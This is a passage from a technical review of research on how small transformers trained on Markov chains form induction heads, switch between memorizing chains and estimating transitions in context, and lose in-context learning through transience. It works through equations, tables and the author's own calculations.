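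Nguyen and Reddy had found a similar dependence on a small bias in the data. In their task, a sequence with more +1 labels than −1 labels is slightly more likely to end with an item labelled +1, and this bias pushes w in the right direction. When they gave every sequence equal numbers of both labels, many more networks failed to learn to copy, and the threshold rose considerably.

The theory also suggests why the formation time hardly depends on pool size. The pool affects the two biases only through averages over its chains, and the stronger bias has the same sign for every chain. A pool of a hundred chains should therefore give nearly the same push on β as an infinite one.

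### Sequence length and the limits of the timing theory

β grows faster than δ, so it largely determines when the induction head forms. If training scores only the last prediction in each sequence, the theory predicts a formation time proportional to L/ln L. If it scores every prediction, as in the main experiments, the time should be proportional to L/(ln L)². Going from 256 to 1,024 states would multiply the formation time by 3.2 in the first case and 2.6 in the second (own arithmetic).

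Other studies also find that longer sequences slow learning. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the median time to learn copying grew in proportion to sequence length in both one-layer and two-layer transformers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads.

For Markov chains, however, the prediction depends on how the network is trained. Gibson and colleagues tested it in a less simplified two-layer network with learned state vectors, full attention matrices and a final MLP. They compared SGD with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. They also compared rotary position encoding with an additive bias, which uses a separate learned number for each distance between positions.

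| Position encoding | Training method | Predictions scored | Effect of sequence length on formation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive bias | SGD | Last | Grows as L/ln L, as predicted |
| Additive bias | SGD | All | Consistent with L/(ln L)² |
| Additive bias | AdamW | Last | Still depends on length |
| Additive bias | AdamW | All | Roughly constant |
| Rotary | AdamW | Last or all | Does not follow the prediction |

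AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. If longer sequences shrink all the gradients by the same factor, the division cancels that factor and the formation time stays the same. Gibson and colleagues attribute the remaining dependence on sequence length in the third row to sampling noise in small batches of 64 sequences. Rotary encoding causes a different problem because it handles position and content through the same weights, while the theory treats them separately.

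The growth of β and δ also depends on the initial attention weights. When these were large, β still grew linearly but much faster, and δ grew roughly quadratically even without the redrawn state. When they were small, neither parameter followed a simple law.

The main experiments use AdamW and rotary encoding, so the theory does not predict how formation time depends on sequence length in those experiments. Its explanation of the plateau and the sudden drop applies more broadly, since the full transformer shows both, but the calculated growth rates apply only to the simplified setting.

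This also makes it uncertain whether the threshold for Markov chains rises with sequence length, as it does in Nguyen and Reddy's task. In that task, longer sequences delay copying, which leaves more time for memorization. With AdamW the delay may disappear, and longer sequences also make a chain easier to identify, which could help retrieval. Park and colleagues used sequences twice as long as Gibson and colleagues did and found a slightly lower threshold, but the two setups differ in other ways. Measuring the threshold at several sequence lengths in one setup would settle the question.

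## Why can a model that estimates go back to memorized chains?

A network whose pool is larger than K₁* learns to estimate transitions in context, but after much more training it can return to memorized chains. Its training loss keeps falling during this change, while its predictions on new chains get worse. Researchers call this loss of in-context estimation transience. It happens because perfect retrieval predicts pool chains better than counting, so memorization still lowers the training loss after the induction head has formed. Gibson and colleagues propose a second threshold, K₂*, above which the pool is too large for the network to memorize usefully and estimation persists.

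### Why training still rewards memorization

With sequences of 256 states, even perfect estimation has a loss about 0.2 nats per prediction above the minimum. A network can close most of this gap, but only by using stored information about the pool. New chains never occur in training, so worse predictions on them do not raise the training loss.

The mixture of two circuits that explained the first threshold also suggests why the return to retrieval takes so long. Retrieval learns slowly while estimation dominates the prediction, but it can keep improving when estimation has almost nothing left to learn. Once retrieval gives the next state a higher probability than estimation does, its share of the prediction grows and it learns faster, through the same feedback that earlier kept the induction head dominant.

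The two methods also need different attention patterns in the second layer. A network with several attention heads could in principle form both. But if its retrieval were perfect, keeping the induction head would not improve its predictions on the training data.

Longer training sequences should weaken the incentive to memorize, because estimation improves as counts accumulate. With 10,000 states per sequence, the average loss from estimation would be about 0.02 nats per prediction higher than from retrieval, a tenth of the gap with 256 states (own arithmetic). Retrieval would still have the lower loss, so longer sequences might delay the return to memorized chains without preventing it.

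### Estimating the second threshold

K₂* is harder to measure than K₁* because a network that still estimates at the end of a run might have memorized its pool with more training. Gibson and colleagues note that the loss is still falling gradually, so they estimate K₂* indirectly.

One estimate comes from the time that memorization takes to return. They measured the interval Δτ between the sharp drop in loss that marks the induction head and the first moment when the training loss falls below that of ideal bigram estimation. A network needs information about the pool to do better than the counting formula on average, so this moment marks the return of memorization. The interval grew with pool size approximately as

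$$\Delta\tau\;\propto\;\frac{1}{(K_2^*-K)^{2}},\qquad K_2^*\approx 7000.$$

The formula makes the interval infinite at K₂*, and most of the growth it predicts occurs in very large pools. The interval for 1,024 chains is only 1.3 times as long as for 128, but it is 3.9 times as long for 3,500 and 96 times as long for 6,300 (own arithmetic). The estimate of 7,000 for K₂* therefore depends heavily on the largest pools in the fit. An interval that grew steeply but stayed finite could look similar over a limited range.

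The other estimate comes from the fraction of chains that the network memorizes. Gibson and colleagues compared the network's loss on each pool chain with that of the counting formula, using about 64 sequences per chain. They counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss was lower by more than 0.001 nats. For each pool size, the memorized fraction rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they fitted that curve to estimate its final level. In pools of about 256 chains or more, the final fraction was below one. A straight line through these final fractions reaches zero at around 5,000 chains.

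The margin of 0.001 nats comes from three networks trained on an unlimited supply of new chains for a million steps. These networks had no pool to memorize, but their losses on 10,000 fixed test chains differed slightly from the formula's, with a mean and standard deviation of about 0.001. If the differences are roughly normal, about 2 percent of chains would pass the test by chance, compared with 16 percent without a margin (own arithmetic). Removing the margin changed the slope of the decline but not its general shape.

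The test can also count a chain as memorized when the network has stored only a little about it, because the margin of 0.001 nats is about half a percent of what a network could gain by knowing the chain. Similarly, Δτ ends when the average loss first drops below that of estimation, which can happen long before the network matches ideal retrieval.

Both values of K₂* are extrapolations. One fitted curve becomes infinite at 7,000, and a fitted straight line reaches zero at 5,000. The main training runs covered pools of 8 to 1,024 chains, and a variant with even attention in the second layer went up to 4,096. Gibson and colleagues do not list in their text the pool sizes they used for the two fits. If the largest was 1,024, the proposed thresholds would be about five and seven times that size.

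The two values agree in order of magnitude, but they lead to different predictions for a pool of 6,000 chains. The fitted curve predicts that the network would eventually do better than estimation, while the straight line predicts that it would memorize no chains. This difference is not surprising given the size of the extrapolations.

It is also unclear why the memorized fraction should reach zero. If capacity were the only limit, a network with room for 500 chains could memorize 500 out of 10,000, or 5 percent, and still gain a little on its training data. For the fraction to reach zero, a large pool would have to prevent the network from memorizing even a subset. This could happen if the other chains made it too hard to recognize the stored ones from the task vector, or if each chain appeared too rarely for the network to learn it within the run. In a million steps, a chain in a pool of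 1,024 generates about 125,000 training sequences, while one in a pool of 7,000 generates about 18,000 (own arithmetic).

### What limits the number of stored chains?

Gibson and colleagues used their reduced model without attention layers to find out which part of the retrieval circuit limits storage. The model's first MLP is the encoder and its second is the decoder, with the task vector between them. This model cannot form an induction head, so they could measure the retrieval circuit's capacity without competition from the usual estimation circuit.

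They defined the storage limit as the largest pool size at which the training loss, averaged over 1,000 steps in a run of 400,000, still falls below that of bigram estimation. They then searched for this limit while changing one part at a time.

| Change to the reduced model | Effect on the storage limit |
|---|---|
| Second hidden layer in the encoder | Almost none |
| Second hidden layer in the decoder | Rises from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000 |
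| Larger task vector, up to about 100 numbers | Grows roughly exponentially |

The encoder's task is easy because ten states form only 100 possible pairs. The decoder must store the transition matrices and find the correct row for each combination of chain and current state. Gibson and colleagues describe the loss from removing one of the decoder's hidden layers as tenfold, although the ranges in the table allow for a larger effect.

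Exponential growth with the size of the task vector is plausible when the vector is used to identify chains. If each number in the vector had only two distinguishable values, ten numbers could label 2^10 = 1,024 chains, and each additional number would double that. But the measured growth is less regular and becomes steeper above about 60 numbers. At about 100 numbers, the decoder can also estimate transitions instead of recognizing chains.

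A larger vector cannot increase storage indefinitely if the decoder stays the same size, because the weights must still hold the transition probabilities. The network begins to leave some chains unmemorized at a pool size of 256. A pool of that size has about 23,000 free probabilities, while the transformer's second MLP has about 33,000 weights (own arithmetic). Pools of 5,000 to 7,000 chains have 450,000 to 630,000 free probabilities, or five to seven for every weight in the whole network. A network near the proposed threshold could therefore store only rough information about most chains, which would still pass the lenient tests for memorization.

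The reduced model helps identify the bottleneck but does not explain the value of K₂*. Its limit exceeds 1,000 chains only when the decoder has two hidden layers, while the transformer's second MLP has one. With one hidden layer, the reduced model stores only about 100 chains, far fewer than the transformer's estimated threshold. This may be because the transformer's second MLP also receives the output of the first MLP, which has already processed the current state.

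The search also has a time limit, so a model that needed more than 400,000 steps to do better than estimation would seem to lack capacity even if it were only slow. Gibson and colleagues therefore call limited capacity the likely cause of the second threshold, but don't claim to have proved it.

Gibson and colleagues use the two thresholds to reconcile earlier accounts. In the item task of Nguyen and Reddy, the switch from memorizing to copying depends on which circuit learns faster. Gibson and colleagues contrast this with settings where the switch looks like a capacity limit, citing a theory by Lu and colleagues (2024). That theory concerns linear attention, which omits the softmax function, so its results do not directly give the number of chains that a transformer with MLPs can store.

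Gibson and colleagues also see a parallel in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. Recent work reports that these models generalize early in training and memorize their training examples later, at a time that depends on the size of the dataset. If the dataset is larger than a threshold that depends on the model, even long training doesn't lead to memorization.

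### Transience in image classification

Singh, Chan and colleagues described transience before the Markov-chain studies did, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers on artificial data that a network could predict either from the context or from associations stored in its weights. In-context learning emerged and then gave way to the stored associations, while the training loss kept falling. Before this paper, researchers had largely assumed that in-context learning would persist once it emerged.

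The effect appeared across a range of model sizes and datasets. Singh and colleagues therefore asked how long developers should train small models, since longer training is a common way to improve a model that takes little compute to run.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* examines the mechanism in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each sequence contains two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image that the network must label. One of the first two images always belongs to the same class as the third. The 12,800 classes keep the same labels throughout training, so the network can either copy the matching image's label or learn each class's label.

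To find out which method the network used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. A network that copies would then give the swapped label, while one that relies on its weights would give the original. At first, the network mostly copied. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it showed signs of both methods and shifted towards using stored labels.

The late method still depended on the context. The network did barely better than chance when the correct label was absent from the sequence. When that label was present but paired with an image of another class, the fully trained network chose it over the other label in 98.7 percent of cases. The network had learned to use stored associations to choose between the labels in the context, a method the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning.

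Both methods use the second attention layer to find a label and copy it to the output. Experiments tested this by combining weights from different stages of training. Putting the second layer's final weights into earlier versions of the network hardly changed its behaviour, except at the very beginning of training. When the first layer kept its weights from a particular stage, the network continued to use that stage's method. The switch therefore happened in the first layer, whose heads changed from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one.

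According to *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, this shared layer explains why copying emerges even though the network later abandons it. Copying could not form quickly on its own in this setup, but the late method helped to build the second layer as it slowly developed, and copying could then use that layer. When the late method was already fully formed, copying did not emerge. The "coopetition" in the title refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition.

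The researchers also made copying persist by using the same image in the context and in the question, instead of two different images from the same class. This removed the long-term advantage of the stored associations. It also supports the general explanation of transience, since the early method survived once further training no longer favoured the later one.

### Does retrieval help estimation emerge in Markov chains?

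Bigram estimation and bigram retrieval also share a component, but in the Markov-chain networks it is in the first attention layer.

| | Images and labels | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| Early method | Copies the label of the matching image | Averages what followed the current state |
| Late method | Uses stored associations to choose a label from the context | Uses the context to choose a stored chain |
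| First attention layer | Changes from the previous position to its own | Copies the previous state in both methods |
| Second attention layer | Copies a label in both methods | Changes from selecting positions to averaging them |

Sharing a component makes cooperation possible but does not prove it. It would be evidence of the same kind of cooperation if the induction head formed later, or not at all, in a network that cannot develop retrieval. The experiments of Gibson and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because their simplified network, like the networks of Edelman and colleagues, learned bigram estimation without a fixed pool of chains to memorize.

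The induction head also formed after about the same number of steps for all pools above K₁*. If developing retrieval sped up the head's formation, we would expect it to form sooner in smaller pools, where memorization is faster. Competition from unigram retrieval might still be canceling out a small speedup.

Supplying the chain's identity sped up memorization and raised the first threshold, but this does not settle the question either. A network that receives the identity can retrieve the correct transitions without first copying the previous state, so retrieval has much less need for the copying component that estimation would share.

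The induction head seems more likely to help bigram retrieval form than the reverse. By the time a network with a pool size between K₁* and K₂* returns to retrieval, forming the induction head has already trained its first layer to copy the previous state, which bigram retrieval also needs. To test this, researchers could transfer that layer into an untrained network and measure whether bigram retrieval then forms sooner.

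## Can a trade-off between fit and complexity predict which method wins?

A formula with three fitted parameters can predict quite accurately when a network moves from estimation to retrieval, at least in tasks simpler than Markov chains. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes training as a gradual shift from a simple predictor that generalizes to a complex one that fits the training data better. The formula does not use the network's weights or circuits, and it has no term for how quickly each circuit forms, which Gibson and colleagues found affects the first threshold, K₁*.

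### Weighing two predictors against each other

The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to the data under given constraints. The two constraints here are that a network learns less from each training sequence than an ideal Bayesian learner would, and that it favours simple solutions.

The formula adds a second level of Bayesian inference above retrieval and estimation, which weighs the two predictors against each other using the training data so far. The network's prediction is then a mixture in which retrieval has weight w:

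$$\hat p = w\,\hat p_{\text{ret}}+(1-w)\,\hat p_{\text{est}},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

The quantity η is the logarithm of the posterior odds, the probability of retrieval divided by that of estimation. After t training steps on a pool of K tasks, it is

$$\eta(t,K)=\gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\ln 2\,\bigl[B_{\text{ret}}(K)^{\beta}-B_{\text{est}}^{\beta}\bigr].$$

| Symbol | Meaning | How the researchers obtain it |
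|---|---|---|
| ΔL | Average loss of estimation minus that of retrieval on training sequences | Computed from the ideal predictors |
| B | Complexity of a predictor, in bits | Measured by compression |
| α | How fast the returns from further training diminish | Fitted |
| β | How strongly complexity counts against a predictor | Fitted |
| γ | Overall scale of the evidence from training | Fitted |

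The first term is the evidence from the training data. For an ideal learner, this evidence would grow in proportion to the number of sequences. The researchers instead assume that the network's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds its floor, falls as a power law, A/t^α, where t is the number of training steps. They sum this excess loss over training to measure how much the network has learned. The sum grows as t^(1−α), so with α = 0.8, ten times as many steps give only 1.6 times as much evidence.

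One step in the derivation is weak. It defines γ as A divided by the average loss of the predictor in question. If each predictor had its own γ, the two evidence terms would be equal and cancel. The final formula uses one γ for both predictors, so its fit to real networks supports it better than the derivation does.

The second term penalizes complexity, using a prior probability of 2^(−B^β) for each predictor, where B is the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute that length in general, so the researchers compress the predictor's Python code, together with any data it needs, and take the smallest result from four compression programs. Retrieval's penalty grows with K because it needs a table of every task in the pool, whereas estimation needs only code.

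Early in training, the penalty dominates and estimation has most of the weight. The evidence for retrieval then builds up until the two terms are equal, which happens at step

$$t^*(K)=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\bigl(B_{\text{ret}}(K)^{\beta}-B_{\text{est}}^{\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

On this view, a network can be roughly Bayesian even when it estimates on a finite pool, behavior that Raventós and colleagues had called non-Bayesian. Retrieval has the lower training loss, but a learner with a strong enough prior toward simple predictors would still use estimation for a while.

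### A worked case

The researchers did not fit the formula to Markov chains, so the values used here, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and γ = 4, are only illustrative. Suppose the code for each predictor compresses to 4,000 bits, and retrieval also stores 100 probabilities of 32 bits each for every ten-state chain.

For 64 chains, retrieval takes 4,000 + 64 × 3,200 = 208,800 bits. Raising the two methods' sizes to the power 0.2 gives 11.59 and 5.25, so the penalty is ln 2 × 6.33 = 4.39. With sequences of 256 states, ΔL is about 0.18 nats per prediction. After 10,000 steps, the evidence is 4 × 10,000^0.2 × 0.18 = 4.54. Subtracting the penalty gives η = 0.15 and a weight of 0.54 for retrieval.

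The same calculation for other pools and training times gives these weights for retrieval (own arithmetic, with ΔL between 0.17 and 0.19):

| Pool size | Penalty | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | Equal weights at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 70 |
| 64 | 4.39 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.94 | over 0.99 | 8,400 |
| 1,024 | 10.29 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 790,000 |

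With eight chains, the switch comes so early that the network would seem to memorize from the start. With 1,024, it would seem to generalize permanently unless someone trained it for about a million steps. ΔL barely changes between these pools, so nearly all the difference comes from the penalty. The timing is very sensitive to the penalty, and with α = 0.8, a 15 percent increase in the penalty doubles the number of steps before the switch.

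### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula on three tasks, none of which requires a network to learn transitions between states:

- In balls and urns, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball, and every draw is independent. This is the closest relative of the Markov-chain task, equivalent to a chain whose rows are all the same. Unigram statistics are therefore enough.
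- Linear regression follows the design of Raventós and colleagues.
- Classification follows the item-and-label task of Nguyen and Reddy, but with noise added to the items.

They trained networks on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks and repeated this for different context lengths, task dimensions and MLP widths. This produced 72 maps of network behaviour, each covering 11 training runs. They fitted α, β and γ separately for each map by matching the mixture's predictions to the network's.

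They also measured where the network's output lies between the two ideal predictors, from 0 for estimation to 1 for retrieval. The fit did not use this relative distance, but it should equal w if the formula is right.

| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of w with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
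| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

For each task, the researchers fitted the parameters on 80 percent of the combinations of pool size and training time and held out the rest. They report close matches on both sets. This is a useful test, but a fairly easy one if the held-out points are scattered among the fitted ones, because each would then have nearby fitted points from the same training run. Predicting an entire run with a new pool size would be harder.

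Three parameters are very few for this purpose. Park and colleagues described their Markov-chain networks as mixtures of predictors, fitting new weights for every pool size and training time. On many of the maps here, that method would need over 900 parameters, and it could not predict conditions outside the fit. The three parameters also seem necessary. Without β, the formula penalizes complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicts memorization much too early.

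The formula led to three further predictions, which the researchers checked on balls and urns with 8 types of ball. First, the relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against t^(1−α), and it did. Second, behaviour should change abruptly near equal odds. The measurements agree, but the researchers took them from S-shaped curves they had fitted to the data, so the choice of curve explains part of the agreement.

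The third and most informative prediction is that the time until the network switches to retrieval should grow more than proportionally with the pool size. To observe the switch in larger pools, the researchers trained for 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million steps on 512, lowering the learning rate during training. The time did grow faster than the pool size, but the last two switches came later than the formula predicted.

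The falling learning rate was meant to correct a mismatch with the formula. With a constant rate, the networks' movement towards retrieval often levelled off early, whereas the formula predicts that it should continue to completion. Lowering the rate brought networks closer to the predicted curve, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the rate's initial rise lasted 500 steps and failed when it lasted 5,000.

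The effect of network size fits the earlier results for Markov chains. Networks with wider MLPs memorized more, and the fitted β fell as the width grew. Because the researchers fitted β separately at each width, the formula describes this effect but does not predict it.

### Where compressed size goes wrong

The size of a program's compressed code is only a rough measure of how difficult the program is for a transformer. In three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items, the networks memorized small pools, although the formula predicted that they would copy a label from the context. The memorizing and copying programs had about the same compressed size and almost the same loss. The researchers restored a good fit by multiplying the size of the copying program by five in these conditions. Copying was therefore harder for the networks than its code size suggested.

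Markov chains would probably cause the same problem. A program that counts transitions is hardly longer than one that counts states, so the penalty does little to explain why real networks stay with unigram estimation at first. The researchers expect extending the formula to all four predictors to be straightforward, but code length does not capture how hard it is to develop two attention layers together.

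The weight w is also fixed during training, so the mixture stays the same throughout a sequence and cannot account for the early ascent in Park and colleagues' networks, whose method changes as the context grows. The researchers fitted the formula only to sequences from the training pool and say that new tasks are a necessary next step.

### Recovering the prior from generated sequences

Because different priors can lead to the same next-state prediction, Aswadi and colleagues used the network's own continuations to recover the prior, with a method called predictive Monte Carlo:

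1. Give the network only a marker for the start of a sequence, or a short prompt.
2. Draw a state from its prediction, add that state to the sequence and repeat for 400 states.
3. Estimate a transition matrix from the counts in the completed sequence.
4. Repeat many times. The matrices are samples from the network's implicit prior if it began with only the marker, and from its posterior if it began with a prompt.

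Long continuations can reveal more than a single prediction. Suppose one network has memorized two coins with chances of heads of 0.9 and 0.1, and another assumes that every chance of heads is equally likely. Both predict 0.5 for the first toss. But in long continuations, the first network produces about 90 percent heads or about 10 percent, while the second can produce any share.

For Markov chains, the justification is a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman. If a process keeps returning to every state and gives equal probability to any two sequences with the same first state and the same transition counts, it is equivalent to drawing a transition matrix at random and running that chain. A trained network satisfies these conditions only approximately. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify the conditions, but they argue that the result is trustworthy where the recovered distribution matches a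 known one.

They trained a separate two-layer network for each pool size from 4 to 2,048, doubling the pool size each time. The chains had ten states, and each training sequence was 1,024 states long. To recover each prior, they generated 1,024 sequences. To recover the posteriors, they generated 128 continuations of each eight-state prompt.

With four chains, the recovered prior resembled the finite pool. The recovered posterior matched that of ideal retrieval after a prompt from a pool chain, and was similar after a prompt from a new chain. As the pool grew, the posterior moved away from that of retrieval and towards the one based on the full Dirichlet distribution.

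The recovered prior is less informative for large pools. A pool of 2,048 random matrices closely resembles the distribution it was drawn from, so the recovered prior could match both. The evidence for estimation in large pools therefore comes mainly from the posteriors.

The matches were looser than for urns or regression. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that 90 free probabilities are hard to recover and that the task is demanding for such a small network. They also note that their reference posteriors leave out the probability of the first state, which matters when the prompt has only eight states. The estimation step probably adds to the mismatch. A sequence of 400 states visits each row about 40 times, so adding one to every count gives a uniform row a fifth of the weight in the estimate (own arithmetic). Even if the network retrieved a stored matrix perfectly, the estimate would be closer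 to uniform than the matrix itself.

Aswadi and colleagues also report transience in a pool of eight chains, where the posterior was first closer to estimation and later closer to retrieval. This is surprising because Park and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues saw bigram estimation only at much larger pool sizes. The comparison included only the two bigram posteriors, so a network that was still using state frequencies could have looked closer to estimation without counting any transitions. The experiment used one random seed per pool size, so the result needs repeating.

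### What if one circuit learns more slowly?

When Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's learning by shrinking one of its gradients, K₁* roughly doubled. The data, the architecture and the ideal predictors stayed the same, so ΔL and the compressed sizes did not change. If α, β and γ keep their fitted values, the formula predicts no shift in K₁*, while the kinetic account predicts the observed shift.

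Refitting the parameters does not solve the problem convincingly. α and γ describe learning, but they control how fast evidence for retrieval builds up, so slower learning would prolong estimation. In the experiment, slower learning instead made more pools end in memorization. A smaller β would shift the boundary in the right direction by reducing the penalty on large tables, but nothing in the experiment made storage easier.

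The formula's prior does allow another correction. The derivation defines the prior as the probability that a particular network and training method will arrive at a predictor, so a slower gradient could count as a larger penalty on estimation. This correction would resemble the factor of five in the classification task. It would make the two accounts compatible, but the formula could predict the shift only if researchers could calculate the extra penalty beforehand.

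The formula also has difficulty explaining the split between random seeds near K₁*. It gives a single weight for each pool size and training time, so when the odds are equal, every network should mix the two predictors equally. The kinetic account does explain the split.

The formula also assumes that each predictor's complexity does not depend on what the network has already learned. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* gives a reason to doubt this because it describes cooperation between methods. If two methods share a component, the second would add less complexity once the network had begun to learn the first.

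Even so, the two accounts largely concern different boundaries. The kinetic account explains K₁*, while the formula mainly predicts the later return from estimation to retrieval. In both accounts, this return happens because retrieval has a lower training loss. In the urn experiments, the return occurred in one-layer networks that never formed an induction head, so it does not depend on losing one.

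Compressed size may also predict the timing partly because it tracks learning speed. In ordinary training runs, a larger table takes up more space and takes longer to learn, so a formula based on size can fit well even if speed is the cause. Only an intervention such as the slowed gradient separates the effects of size and speed.

The accounts do make different predictions for very large pools. Under the formula, estimation can last forever only if retrieval loses its advantage in training loss, and for ten-state chains ideal retrieval keeps that advantage in any pool of practical size. With the illustrative parameters above, a network trained on 7,000 chains would switch to retrieval after about 12 million steps (own arithmetic), whereas Gibson and colleagues propose that a network trained on about that many chains never switches.

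If a network trained on 10,000 chains returned to retrieval, that would count against their second threshold, though continued estimation would not confirm it.

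## How do transitions common to all sequences compete with those of the current sequence?

A network can also predict from global bigram statistics, the transition frequencies averaged over all training sequences. The weights store these as one table with a row for each current state, so a given state gets the same prediction in every sequence. Retrieval instead stores many tables and uses the sequence to choose among them. None of the four predictors in Park et al. and Gibson et al. is a single averaged table, although retrieval starts from one.

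In a pool of unrelated chains, the averaged transition table predicts very little. It is much more useful in ordinary text, where many transitions are common to all documents. Researchers therefore designed other tasks to study how such a table competes with transitions specific to one sequence.

### How much the pool average predicts

Suppose all K chains are equally likely, and ignore the small differences in how often they visit a given state. For one current state, the pool average gives the next state j the probability

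$$\bar T_j=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}T^{(k)}_j.$$

Across all training sequences, j follows the current state with this same frequency. The average loss is therefore the entropy of the averaged row, while a uniform guess has a loss of ln C. The gain over a uniform guess is the difference:

$$G=\ln C+\sum_j\bar T_j\ln\bar T_j.$$

To approximate G, write $\bar T_j=1/C+\varepsilon_j$, where the deviations $\varepsilon_j$ sum to zero. Expanding the logarithm to second order leaves

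$$G\approx\frac C2\sum_j\varepsilon_j^2.$$

Under the Dirichlet(1) distribution, one entry of a row has variance (C − 1)/(C²(C + 1)). Averaging K independent rows divides this by K, and the sum contains C such terms, so the expected gain is

$$\mathbb E[G]\approx\frac{C}{2}\cdot C\cdot\frac{C-1}{C^2(C+1)K}=\frac{C-1}{2(C+1)K}.$$

For ten states, this gives the following values (own arithmetic). The last column compares them with the 0.374 nats a predictor would gain by knowing the chain.

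| Pool size | Gain from the pool average, in nats | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.006 | 1.7% |
| 1,024 | 0.0004 | 0.1% |

The approximation is slightly too high for the smallest pools. With a single chain, it gives 0.41 nats instead of the exact 0.374. If the chains have unequal probabilities $p_k$, $\sum_k p_k^2$ replaces $1/K$.

The gain shrinks because the chains' deviations from uniform are independent and mostly cancel when averaged. Near the first threshold, at 64 to 94 chains, the averaged table captures less than 2 percent of the predictable structure, so it is too weak to explain why networks below the threshold fail to develop estimation. Retrieval is a much stronger competitor there because it keeps the chains separate.

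### A fixed table with exceptions

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed a task in which most transitions are common to all sequences. The states are 65 text characters, and transitions follow one table of frequencies from a small Shakespeare dataset, except after a few trigger characters. For each sequence, the researchers draw an output character for every trigger, and that character follows the trigger throughout the sequence. For example, t might always be followed by s in one sequence and by m in another.

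The network can predict what follows an ordinary character from a stored table of transitions, but after a trigger it has to find what followed that trigger earlier in the sequence. Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy on the characters that follow triggers, starting from each trigger's second occurrence. A two-layer transformer exceeded 99 percent when the triggers were the same in all sequences and reached 95 percent when they changed between sequences. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 percent.

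The induction head responded only to the trigger characters when these were fixed, but to every repeated character when the triggers changed. In the second case, the successor it copied competed with the prediction from the stored table. The network often predicted the copied character when the table gave that character a low probability.

Bayes' rule would lead to the same policy. Suppose a character has a 10 percent chance of being a trigger, and it has occurred once, followed by some character j. The probability that j would follow is 1/65 for a trigger and the table's probability for an ordinary character. If the table's probability is 0.001, the chance that the character is a trigger rises to 63 percent, and seeing j follow it a second time raises the chance to 99.9 percent. If the table's probability is 0.3, one occurrence lowers the chance to under 1 percent (own arithmetic).

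### What each layer stores

To follow the learning process, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network. They froze the input and output vectors and several weight matrices at random values, and they used one linear feed-forward layer after the second attention layer. Each trained matrix could then act as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors as a sum of products:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^{\top}$$

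Here $u_i$ is an input vector, $v_j$ an output vector and $\alpha_{ij}$ the strength of their association. If the vectors are nearly orthogonal, the dot product of $Wu_i$ with $v_j$ is about $\alpha_{ij}$. By my calculation, random vectors of 128 numbers, the size used here, typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 in magnitude. Bietti and colleagues prove that gradient descent on one such matrix produces a sum of this form, because each update adds outer products of these vectors in proportion to the error in the predicted probabilities.

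They then wrote down a set of memories that would solve the task:

| Part of the network | What it associates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | Each position with the one before it | Copies the previous character |
| Second attention layer, matching weights | Each trigger with its copied form | Finds what followed the trigger |
| Second attention layer, output weights | Each character found with its output vector | Predicts that character |
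| Feed-forward layer | Each character with the log-probabilities of its successors | Predicts from the global table |

The first three rows describe an induction head. In the last row, softmax converts the log-probabilities back into the global transition probabilities. If the triggers are fixed, the feed-forward layer can leave them out, so the two methods do not conflict. If the triggers change, no fixed division between characters works, so the network has to combine the two predictions according to context.

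### The order of learning

When Bietti and colleagues trained all parts together, the network learned the global table quickly and formed the induction head later. To study the head alone, they removed the feed-forward layer, scored only the predictable output characters, and froze different parts of the network for the first 300 steps.

The head developed from the output backwards. Its output weights could learn while both layers still attended evenly to the whole sequence, because the correct output character always occurs somewhere in the context and other characters may not. The matching weights began learning only after the output weights had learned their associations. The second layer's matching weights were easier to learn before the first layer's than after, although training both together seemed to help. This agrees with the simplified network of Gibson and colleagues, where the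 second layer's preference for matching positions grows faster than the first layer's preference for the previous position.

The first layer learned to attend to the previous token sooner at early positions than at late ones. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a trigger's first occurrence is enough to identify its output and usually comes early.

Late in joint training, the feed-forward layer moved slightly away from the global table, and the head's output weights became less accurate by the researchers' measure. This need not make the predictions worse. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer, which also receives the output of attention, may use it to decide between the two predictions.

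In-context learning was slower when the data had fewer triggers or used only rare characters as fixed triggers, both of which reduce the number of examples the output weights can learn from. It was also slower when the triggers changed between sequences, which increases the number of characters the matching weights must recognize.

Copying also depended on how the output characters were chosen. When they were drawn uniformly, the network could copy both common and unusual successors. When they were drawn from the global table, the network was less accurate on outputs from a different distribution. More varied training data therefore led to more general copying, much as a larger pool of chains leads to estimation that works on new chains.

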